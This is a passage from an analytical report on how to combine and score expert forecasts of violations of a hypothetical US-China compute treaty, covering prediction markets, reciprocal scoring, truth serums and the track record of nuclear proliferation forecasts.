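An organiser can also give more weight to people with good records. Martin's combined forecast does this for the Good Judgment data. The most accurate forecaster gets ten times the weight of the least accurate, and people who update often also get more weight, on a similar scale. The formula uses only the most recent 72% of forecasts on each question, then makes their weighted mean more extreme by a factor of 1.5.

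If the expert who said 30% had ten times the weight of each of the other four, the mean before any push would be 23%. If the expert who said 1% had that weight instead, it would be 4%. The weights could therefore matter as much as the rule, so it is important that past accuracy predicts accuracy on this kind of question.

Past scores are often misleading for rare events. Suppose two forecasters answer 50 questions about events that each have a 5% chance of happening. The first correctly says 5% every time, and the second says 1%. The second will have the better Brier score if at most one of the events happens, which has a 28% chance. Forecasters could more easily establish a good record on elections and trade talks, but that record might not show that they can distinguish a 1% chance of cheating from a 5% chance.

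Cooke's method weights experts by their answers to test questions about other subjects instead of by their track records, and the weights can be very unequal. Suppose one of the five experts has a calibration score of 0.5, the others have the earlier example's 0.006, and all give equally narrow ranges. The best-scoring expert would get 95% of the weight, so the combined forecast would depend almost entirely on that person. It would be 29% if that expert said 30%, and 1.5% if that expert said 1%.

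For cases where forecasters have no scores, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues tried weighting them by signs of knowledge and good reasoning, such as engagement with the question and willingness to change their minds. On three datasets, most of these weighting rules performed about equally well, and most beat the plain mean and the median. Their similar performance suggests that an organiser needn't spend long choosing among them.

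### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price is the combined forecast. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so people who are willing to bet money on their opinions have more influence. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues studied geopolitical tournaments and found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by cancelling random errors. Markets also reduced shared bias and drew more useful information from the participants.

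A ten-year market on treaty violations would work much less well, because traders could not use their money for anything else until it closed. Suppose the true chance of a finding of violation is 2% and the contract costs 5 cents. A trader could bet against it by paying 95 cents for a 98% chance of $1, an expected profit of about 3% over the decade. In a savings account at 4% a year, the same 95 cents would grow to $1.41. On these terms, a trader who knew the true chance would have no reason to correct any price between about 1.4 and 34 cents. An exchange that paid interest on deposits could remove most of this problem.

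People also tend to overpay for long shots, because a small stake offers a large prize. Someone betting against a long shot risks a lot to win a little, which discourages the trades that would lower the price. Fees make this worse, since a one-cent fee is half the value of a two-cent contract. If prices move in whole cents, a 0.6% chance and a 1.4% chance both round to one cent.

Few people would trade in a prediction market on such an obscure question, so one determined buyer could move the price. A government might cheaply make its own violation look unlikely. Officials with secret evidence would be the most valuable traders, but their employers would forbid them to trade, partly because a sudden change in price could reveal what they knew. If the market opened before any agreement existed, the exchange would also have to cancel every bet if the governments never signed. Traders who gave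 signing a 5% chance would expect a 95% chance of getting their money back with no profit.

### Bayesian networks

Combining answers to one question is simpler than combining answers to its parts. A Bayesian network combines answers to the parts using a diagram, in which arrows link each event to the events that depend on it, and a table of conditional probabilities for each event. Different experts can fill in different tables.

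Suppose diplomats give a 30% chance that US-China relations collapse after the agreement starts. Specialists on China put the chance of a violation at 10% if relations hold and 40% if they collapse. Inspectors expect to find 60% of violations if relations hold but only 30% if relations collapse, because they would lose access. The chance of a violation is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 19%, and the chance of a violation that inspectors find is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.8%. Multiplying the 19% by the inspectors' average success rate of 51% would give 9.7%, which is too high because violations are more likely if relations collapse, which is also when inspectors would find a smaller share of them.

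Martin's January 2026 preprint tested Bayesian networks on geopolitical forecasts, but did not use them to combine parts of a question in this way. It used them to predict whether an event would happen from features of each individual forecast: the stated probability, its distance from the group's combined forecast, the time left before the question closed and the forecaster's past accuracy. The data covered 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 questions.

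Martin compared the methods by how often they ranked an event that happened above one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The weighted and extremized group forecast scored 0.985, the best network scored 0.940, and the best logistic regression scored 0.839. Adding the time left and past accuracy did not improve the networks, perhaps because the group forecast already reflected both. The networks also had to sort each measurement into a few broad categories, which lost some information.

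The result is a good reason not to replace a well-made average with this kind of network. It is weak evidence about networks built from experts' answers to sub-questions. It also doesn't support extremizing, because pushing all the combined forecasts outward by the same factor doesn't change their ranking.

### What to publish beside the number

The plain mean seems the best headline figure for a small panel that has discussed the same reports. The evidence for extremizing comes from large crowds and fairly common events, and a log-odds average depends too heavily on whether someone wrote 1% or 0.01%. The mean may well be too high if the largest answers are careless, so the organiser should also report the median and the log-odds average.

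The organiser should choose the rule before seeing any answers. Otherwise, someone who wanted the agreement could report 1.3% and an opponent 9.6% from the same five experts' answers. The organiser should publish the rule, any weights and, if the result was pushed outward from a starting point, that point and the factor used.

It should also list the individual answers, without names if necessary. Five experts who all said 9.6% would have the same mean as these five, but a government should treat the two panels differently. When the answers are far apart, further research is more likely to change the forecast.

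The reasons for the disagreement are often the most useful part. Perhaps the expert who said 30% thinks China finished a secret data centre before the agreement began, while the others assumed it would have to build one under inspection. Intelligence agencies could then look for the site. If the experts differ because one counted technical breaches as violations, the organiser should correct the misunderstanding and ask again before averaging the forecasts.

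## Scoring forecasts that resolve late or never

Nobody can tell from a single agreement whether a forecast of 9.6% or 1.3% was the better one. The usual remedy is to score forecasters on many questions, but there will never be enough compute treaties for that. Suppose the true chance that a party violates such a treaty is 10%. One forecaster always says 10%, and another always says 2%. Their Brier scores compare as follows:

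| Outcome | Chance | Score for saying 10% | Score for saying 2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 10% | 0.8100 | 0.9604 | 0.1504 |
| No violation | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | −0.0096 |

The overconfident forecaster does slightly better nine times out of ten and much worse the tenth time. The average difference is 0.1 × 0.1504 − 0.9 × 0.0096 = 0.0064 per question. The two possible differences are 0.16 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.16 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.048, more than seven times the average. Over *n* independent questions, the better forecaster's expected lead grows to 0.0064*n*, but the standard deviation grows only to 0.048√*n*. The lead reaches two standard deviations when

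0.0064*n* = 2 × 0.048√*n*, so √*n* = 15 and *n* = 225.

If the true rate is *q* and the forecast is a mistaken *p*, the same steps give *n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*)/(*p* − *q*)². Distinguishing a true rate of 2% from a mistaken forecast of 1% would take more than 3,100 questions.

A ten-year agreement between the United States and China supplies two questions, one per party, so 225 questions would take more than 1,100 years of such agreements. That estimate is optimistic, because cheating by one party makes cheating by the other more likely. Asking every year instead of every decade doesn't help, because the yearly chances would be about 1% and 0.2%, and separating those takes about 2,300 party-years, which is about as many years of two-party agreements. A treaty with 100 members would produce questions faster, but mostly about countries with too few chips to break it. After 20 questions, there is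 still a 39% chance that the forecaster who always says 2% has the better score.

### A score that punishes false certainty

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, which makes it a strictly proper scoring rule. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use another rule with this property, the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, the expected penalty is

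−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The two rules treat overconfidence very differently. The last two columns below show how much worse each forecast does on average than a correct 10%.

| Forecast | Brier score if a violation occurs | Logarithmic penalty if a violation occurs | Average cost of the error, Brier | Average cost of the error, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
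| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.9 | 0.0064 | 0.084 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 | 0.0098 | 0.37 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite | 0.0100 | Infinite |

If the true probability is 10%, the expected Brier penalty for error is only about 1.5 times as large for a forecast of 0.1% as for a forecast of 2%. Under the logarithmic score it is more than four times as large, and a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. The logarithmic score would also need fewer questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 10% from one who says 2%, about 145 instead of 225, but treaties would still take more than 700 years to supply that many.

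The logarithmic score penalizes confident misses heavily, which is a drawback when the recorded outcome may be wrong. A forecaster who rightly gives a compliant party a 0.1% chance of a violation takes a penalty of 6.9 if the authority then wrongly finds one, and that single penalty could outweigh decades of good forecasts.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

If the outcome comes too late or not at all, an organiser can score forecasters against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person for coming close to another group's median forecast. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to choose.

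Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in a preprint, *Reciprocal Scoring*, using ten short-term questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The accuracy group could win prizes for accurate forecasts, the reciprocal group for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the lottery group by chance. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the researchers scored whole ranges instead of single estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the lottery group.

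The experiment is encouraging evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates effort, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The superforecasters on the panel were competing on accuracy, and the questions resolved within a month, so the reciprocal group was predicting the forecasts of people who would soon be scored against real outcomes. On a treaty question, neither group would soon have an outcome to be scored against.

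A second study by Karger and colleagues came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change American deaths from COVID-19, with each person's prize depending on the other team's medians. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their median forecast for deaths that year without any new policy was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. Other projections at the time were similar, so the scoring method may not have caused the error. But the method didn't reveal the error either, since both teams could earn good scores while making the same mistake.

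Forecasters rewarded for agreeing can also agree without effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. If one is known to work hard and report the result, the others do best by working hard too. The researchers therefore recommend recruiting people with strong records, keeping team membership secret and watching how participants reason. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

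Secret evidence is a more serious problem for treaty forecasts. Suppose an intelligence officer has read a report that justifies a 40% forecast, but expects the other group, which hasn't read it, to say 10%. The officer would get a better score by saying 10%. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This argument doesn't extend to classified reports. An organiser could put cleared officers in both groups, but if the report were false, as Curveball's claims about Iraqi weapons were, both groups would be wrong and still score well.

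Reciprocal scoring still has one clear use here, which is to score forecasts of what China would do if outside pressure made it sign, even if nobody ever applies that pressure. In the COVID-19 study, participants assumed that the government adopted each policy immediately with all else equal, so they did not have to guess what a policy's adoption implied about the world.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

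*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a way to pay experts without giving them a reason to hide unpopular views. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers score highly if they turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions of the group's answers.

Suppose 30% of experts answer that China would violate the reference case's limit, but the experts predicted, on average, that only 15% would give that answer. Leaving aside the score for predictions, those who said yes receive ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and those who said no receive ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. Answering honestly raises an expert's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately expects a violation will usually expect that view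 to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes experiments in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and people paid by their scores answered more honestly. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, also found that honesty improved in large surveys where the researchers knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed.

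These experiments show that the method can stop people from lying about what they think, but experts on compute treaties are more likely to be sincerely mistaken than to lie. A related rule is designed to find the correct answer by choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. MIT News reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on subjects such as state capitals and medical diagnoses. On those questions, some people know the answer and also know that most others don't. Perhaps a few intelligence officers have that kind of knowledge about a hidden data centre, but nobody has it about what a government will decide in eight years.

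The method also depends on large samples. In a panel of 12, with the same average prediction of 15%, two people who expect a violation would make up 17% and earn a small reward. If one of them changed their mind, the other would make up 8% and be penalized.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a prediction market that needs no outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last trader's forecast then stands in for the truth, and earlier traders are paid for moving the market closer to it. If *r* is the last trader's probability, a trader who moves the forecast from *p* to *p′* earns

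*r* ln(*p′*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)).

A trader who raises the forecast of a violation from 10% to 20% gains 0.13 if the last trader says 30% and loses 0.04 if the last trader says 10%. The final few traders receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the last trader. If the organiser wants an average of 40 traders paid on their forecasts and ten paid a flat fee, the market should have a 1 in 50 chance of closing after each forecast.

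The reasoning is that the last trader has seen everyone's forecasts and so knows more than earlier traders. If all traders repeat the same number regardless of what they know, nobody improves on anyone else, so they all earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that traders start from the same prior and that their evidence is independent given the true outcome. They call tests with real people the most important next step.

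*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out how much power the last trader has, and shows what can go wrong when two populations have different priors. Suppose American traders start from a 30% chance that China would cheat and Chinese traders from 5%. A Chinese trader who expects an American to come last has to forecast American opinion or lose money. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, or giving the last places to trusted people. Either change would reduce the influence of one eccentric or bribed trader, but the organiser still wouldn't know which population was right.

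A simpler design pays out on the market's own final prices. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble, because no underlying value holds prices down. The organisers of one market on whether scientific results would replicate paid out on final prices because the replications took far longer than planned. The market's forecasts turned out to be correct for 75% of the results, but the traders had expected payouts to depend on the replications, so this success doesn't answer the objection.

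*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market using evidence that traders submit. Traders would gain by withholding evidence that hurt their position, so the design is meant to keep the effect of selective submission very small. That would be hard for a compute treaty if one government held most of the evidence.

### Early indicators and conditional trees

Forecasters can also answer short-term questions that bear on a question that resolves late or never, though choosing them is difficult. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock for clusters of short-term questions that indicate which of several futures is emerging.

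*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, describes a method for finding short-term questions that bear on a long-term forecast. Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events by certain dates would most change their estimate that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. The size of that advantage is uncertain because it is based on eight people's judgements, some of them made very quickly.

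The study measures a question's value of information by how much its answer is expected to improve the forecaster's logarithmic score on the long-term question. For the reference case, the calculation starts from the 20% chance of a violation. As in the earlier example, 30% of violators and 10% of compliant parties refuse a particular inspection. A refusal therefore has a 14% chance of happening. It would raise the forecast to 42.86%, and its absence would lower the forecast to 16.28%. The gain on each branch is

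- after a refusal: 0.4286 ln(0.4286/0.2) + 0.5714 ln(0.5714/0.8) = 0.1344
- after no refusal: 0.1628 ln(0.1628/0.2) + 0.8372 ln(0.8372/0.8) = 0.00455

Weighting these by their chances gives 0.14 × 0.1344 + 0.86 × 0.00455 = 0.0227. Learning for certain whether the party violates would be worth −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.500, so the inspection question is worth 4.5% of the maximum. Other indicators, with invented rates, compare like this:

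| Event in the first two years | Chance if the party is a violator | Chance if it complies | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed declaration deadline | 35% | 25% | 26% | 18% | 0.8% |
| Refused inspection | 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% | 4.5% |
| Large unexplained gap in chip accounts | 25% | 2% | 76% | 16% | 10.4% |
| Defector with conclusive documents | 1% | 0% | 100% | 19.8% | 0.6% |

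A defector's documents would settle whether a state had complied, but they are so unlikely to appear that a question about them is worth less than one about a late declaration. Most real indicators are also weak. The best question in the study by McCaslin and colleagues had 6.3% of the maximum value, and the best popular question had 0.28%.

Joining two of the indicators makes a small tree, with these forecasts of a violation at the ends of its branches:

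| | Gap in chip accounts | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection refused | 90% | 36% |
| No refusal | 71% | 13% |

The 90% is probably too high. It depends on the assumption that a refusal makes a gap no more likely once we know whether a party is cheating. In practice, an honest party that turned inspectors away would also find it harder to explain missing chips.

Within a few years, an organiser could score whether forecasters predicted the indicators and whether they then changed their long-term forecasts as they had said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking the latter when their own questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the indicators, with a matching conditional pair for each. But someone could predict every refused inspection and still be wrong about what a refusal means for the long-term outcome, and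 only that outcome can test the link. Reciprocal scoring could partly fill this gap. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes also using it to score people on how well they predict others' judgements of which questions are most informative.

Governments may also learn which indicators people are watching. A government that cheats carefully would file every declaration on time. If violators missed fewer deadlines than honest parties, a late declaration would be weak evidence of compliance.

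### Opening the files decades later

Documents released later may answer some questions that look unanswerable now. Moscow's admissions about the Krasnoyarsk radar and its biological weapons came years too late for forecasters to use. A compute treaty could require each party to deposit sealed inspection files, chip accounts and intelligence assessments, and to publish their hashes immediately so that nobody could alter the files unnoticed. Forecasters would register their probabilities along with a rule for resolving the question from the files once they were opened, perhaps after 30 years.

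The benefit would be fewer wrong outcomes. In the reference case, public findings misclassify 140 of 1,000 parties. If the files eventually revealed 80% of violations and wrongly implicated 1% of compliant parties, the number misclassified would fall to 48. A government could still leave incriminating papers out of the deposit, so reaching 80% would depend on other sources, such as defectors and the rival's intelligence files.

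Archives also open selectively. Outsiders learned much about Soviet violations because the Soviet system was collapsing, and a government that survives can keep its files closed. If organisers annulled every question whose files stayed closed, the remaining questions might mostly concern countries that had changed regime, and the violation rate among them could be misleading. The registered rule should therefore specify what happens to a question if a government refuses to open its files.

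A distant reward is also a weak incentive. At 4% interest, $100 payable in 30 years is worth $31 today. An organiser could pay most of the prize soon, based on reciprocal scores or early indicators, and hold back the rest until the files open. Forecasters who copied the expected consensus would then risk losing the withheld part.

Governments regularly declassify old files, so forecasters could start now, rather than wait 30 years, by predicting what the next release will show about compliance disputes in the 1980s or 1990s. Historians who already know the answers could not take part. The exercise would have far fewer than 225 independent cases, too few to show whether a forecaster who says 10% is more accurate than one who says 2%, but it might identify people who are regularly certain and wrong. It could also test reciprocal panels on real treaty violations, with answers available within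 months.

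## How accurate forecasts of this kind have been

Few researchers have scored forecasts that cover a period as long as a ten-year compute agreement. The closest test began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. He repeated the exercise in 1997 and added questions about borders. The last deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

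The samples were small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of the 47 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. Each time, participants judged 21 possible proliferators. A state counted as a proliferator only if it officially declared that it had nuclear weapons and had carried out a verifiable test. The border questions covered 40 territorial disputes and secessionist movements. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

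The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score a forecaster would have got by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that ended up happening. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Question and horizon | How often it happened | Base rate | Experts on the topic | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
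| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts' error was about a third of the base rate's at ten years, the reference case's horizon, and half of the base rate's at 25 years. Many sceptics of long-range forecasting would have expected larger errors. But on borders, experts did no better than other participants, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than the base rate. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy on both topics, most of all at 25 years.

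The nuclear scores depend on very few events. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006, and no other state on the lists met the definition. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by Tetlock and colleagues to three commentators, gives the example of a government that acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30%. It would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But the only five-year case was Pakistan, on the 1997 list, so the 82% must mean that 9 of 11 experts gave Pakistan at least 30%. The same rule would have produced about 11 false alarms.

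Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they say the questions were easy and the historical period calm. Their statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate observations, which makes the experts' advantage look more certain than three events can justify.

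### Ranking countries is easier than judging one

The proliferation experts did better mainly because they distinguished likely proliferators from unlikely ones. Their 25-year forecasts averaged 72% for events that happened and 9% for events that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the other participants. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues also measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the others fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

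Experts would have much less opportunity to use this skill when forecasting compliance with a compute agreement between the United States and China. Much of their good score came from recognising that states like Sweden were unlikely to build a bomb, and a two-party treaty would include no such easy cases. Iran, the hardest case on the nuclear list, is a better comparison. Experts gave it a 52% chance of openly acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years and the other forecasters gave it 46%, but Iran did not do so in that time. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' advantage would have nearly disappeared if every question had been as hard as Iran.

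One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, suggested that expertise helps most when an outcome has regular causes that outsiders do not already know. Building a nuclear weapon has well-defined requirements, but borders change for many unrelated reasons. Forecasting a compute violation involves both kinds of problem. Specialists can judge whether a state could assemble the chips, electricity and building needed to exceed the limit secretly. Whether it would decide to cheat depends on a few people and a particular crisis, as border changes often do. The study therefore supports relying on experts more to judge whether a state could cheat than to predict whether it would.

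An organiser could not tell from past forecasts whether to raise or lower a panel's forecast of treaty violations to correct for bias. Average forecasts of nuclear proliferation were about right at ten years and six percentage points too high at 25 years. Average forecasts of border changes were slightly too low at every horizon.

Most participants who put the risk over five years at 10% or above raised their longer forecasts by too little. A constant risk of 10% over five years comes to 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Smaller increases would be justified if the true risk fell over time, but Tetlock and colleagues doubt that it did in these years. For a compute agreement, an organiser could ask participants to forecast over both three and ten years and explain how they got from one forecast to the other.

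Another commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (Poast, 2023), welcomes the study for scoring forecasts systematically instead of relying on a few memorable successes and failures. According to the reply, Poast also argued that policymakers need to know what would raise or lower a risk more than they need to know how high it is. The nuclear and border questions were not conditional on any policy or agreement, so good scores on them do not show that people can forecast what a state would do under a new treaty.

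### Good calibration can hide errors about rare events

The proliferation experts' calibration error was only 0.002, where zero is perfect. This error is the average squared gap between the probabilities they stated and how often the events happened, so mistakes about rare events barely raise it.

Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the organisers told them to choose zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. If the experts also answered zero 65% of the time, and those events really had a 5% chance, the mistake would add 0.65 × 0.05², or 0.0016, to the calibration error, so an expert who treated every 5% risk as impossible could still appear almost perfectly calibrated.

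This scale can at least express a 10% to 25% chance of a deliberate violation, but it can't express many of the numbers behind such a forecast. For example, the reference case's 5% chance of a false accusation over ten years is about 0.5% a year. The study provides no evidence that experts can distinguish 0.5% from 0.05% or 4%.

In 1997, participants in the same study estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their forecasts show how rare events can favor the wrong forecasters.

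| | Proliferation experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Forecast for 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Forecast for 100 years | 40% | 42% |
| Logarithmic penalty, since no war happened by 2022 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Penalty if a war had happened by 2007 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

The experts have the better score so far, but 25 years without a nuclear war are very weak evidence that their forecasts were better. On average, the experts put the chance of that outcome at 89% and the others put it at 82%. Someone who began undecided between the two groups should now favour the experts by only 52% to 48%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the annual risk was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28%.

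Forecasters who call treaty violations extremely unlikely would benefit in the same way. They might keep their excellent records even after a violation if the government that discovered it did not disclose it.

### The scores leave out secret breaches

None of the three events that shaped the nuclear scores was a violation of the NPT. India and Pakistan had never joined it, and North Korea had announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. Secret work on a weapon counted as a non-event if the state never tested one, however serious the breach.

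The experts' average forecasts can be compared with what outsiders later learned about secret nuclear work.

| State | Experts' average 25-year forecast of an open test | Secret work that outsiders discovered |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 72% | A weapons programme while it was still an NPT member |
| Iran | 52% | An enrichment plant at Natanz; Iran denies seeking weapons |
| Iraq | 37% | An enrichment programme |
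| South Korea | 5% | Experiments that produced small quantities of fissile material |
| Libya | In a group of 12 that averaged 4% | A weapons programme |
| Syria | Not asked | A building that was very likely a reactor; Syria denied it |

The experts were forecasting open proliferation rather than covert breaches, so these figures are not errors. An expert could reasonably have believed that South Korea might experiment in secret but would never test a bomb. Some of the secret work also began before anyone made the forecasts. Still, the table is a rough check on whether forecasts of open proliferation could have served as warnings of covert breaches. They would have drawn attention to North Korea, Iran and Iraq, which were already under suspicion. They would have been of little use for South Korea and probably for Libya, although Libya's figure may have been well above its group's average.

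Syria's absence from the list of countries may be the most relevant result for a compute agreement. The researchers chose countries that had a current or abandoned weapons programme, or an obvious capacity to build a weapon. That was sensible, but it limited the list to what outsiders knew or suspected. A panel on compute limits would not overlook China or the United States, but it could still fail to list a way of cheating.

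### Warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons

Most earlier predictions of proliferation came without numbers, so nobody can score them properly, but they clearly tended to overestimate how many states would go nuclear. President Kennedy, quoted by Logan in an opinion article for U.S. News, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 only seven states had built or tested a nuclear weapon, including Israel, which did not admit it. Tetlock and colleagues put the total in 2023 at nine.

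In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told President Kennedy that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built weapons later, but the other four never built any. McNamara should have expected two new nuclear states by 1973 if "might" meant a 25% chance for each country, and six if it meant 75%.

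In *Predicting Proliferation* (Brookings Institution, 2009), Yusuf surveyed forecasts of nuclear proliferation made since the start of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate, and mostly too pessimistic. Weapons spread more slowly than most experts had expected, and independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. Before China's first nuclear test in 1964, forecasters worried mainly about industrialised countries. They then turned to the developing world, and by the 1980s many treated proliferation there as inevitable.

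One likely reason is that forecasters paid too much attention to which states could build a bomb and too little to which ones wanted to. The 1988 and 1997 data fit this explanation. The reply by Tetlock and colleagues lists eight states that had reason to fear their neighbours and the means to build nuclear weapons but never tested one. Non-experts gave higher probabilities than experts for six of them, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. Both main parties to a compute limit would be able to cheat, so a forecast based on capability would greatly exaggerate the risk.

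A warning that does not come true may still have been reasonable. Kennedy warned that nuclear weapons might spread "unless we are successful" in preventing it, and the United States then helped to create the NPT and pressed several allies not to build weapons. If these efforts worked, his forecast for a world without them may have been sound. Forecasts about compute could be misjudged in the same way. If a government responded to a predicted 25% chance of cheating by paying for more inspections, and no cheating followed, critics might wrongly conclude that the prediction had been too high.

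### What intelligence agencies got right and wrong

Intelligence agencies often forecast secret conduct, but they have rarely published scores for their accuracy. Abbot Smith, who worked on the CIA's national estimates, writes in the once-secret article *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that trainees always asked him how accurate the estimates had been. He admits that his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge. It also notes that the information needed to check a precise forecast may be secret or untrustworthy. Both problems would affect anyone checking a treaty forecast.

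Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of those he could test were correct. The early ones were highly inaccurate and the later ones highly accurate, and he concludes that the agencies had learned from their failures.

This is encouraging, because intentions are hard for a treaty forecaster to judge. But the 80% figure does not measure calibration, and it should be compared with the accuracy of a simple guess. If only 15% of the countries had gone on to seek weapons, an analyst who always said "no" would have been right 85% of the time. The assessments also predate the NPT, so they did not address whether a state would secretly break a promise that inspectors were checking. Neither Miller's study nor the one by Tetlock and colleagues scores forecasts of that kind.

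The improvement may also be hard to repeat. American agencies assessed many countries over the decade and could learn from their mistakes. Under a two-party compute agreement, they would assess only one rival, and the agreement might end before they learned whether their first assessment was right.

An American intelligence estimate from 1964 shows that errors can be most likely where secrecy is greatest. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* reports that the agencies were right about India and wrong about Israel, which went to great lengths to hide its programme. The Wilson Center notes that they also correctly judged West Germany unlikely to build weapons, because of public opinion, its leaders' attitudes, safeguards and its agreements with allies. For anyone forecasting covert violations, the link between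 secrecy and error matters more than the overall record of two correct judgements out of three.

The agencies have also erred in the opposite direction from the one Yusuf found. An article in Good Authority reports that since the 1960s they have underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. By this account, the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 was a major exception, and underestimates like those of North Korea's progress are more typical.

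The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Forecasters may expect too many states to build weapons, while analysts underestimate how far a particular programme has advanced. If both tendencies carried over to compute, a government should be sceptical of predictions that cheating is almost certain. But if it found evidence of 60,000 hidden H100e, it should seriously consider that the real number was much larger.

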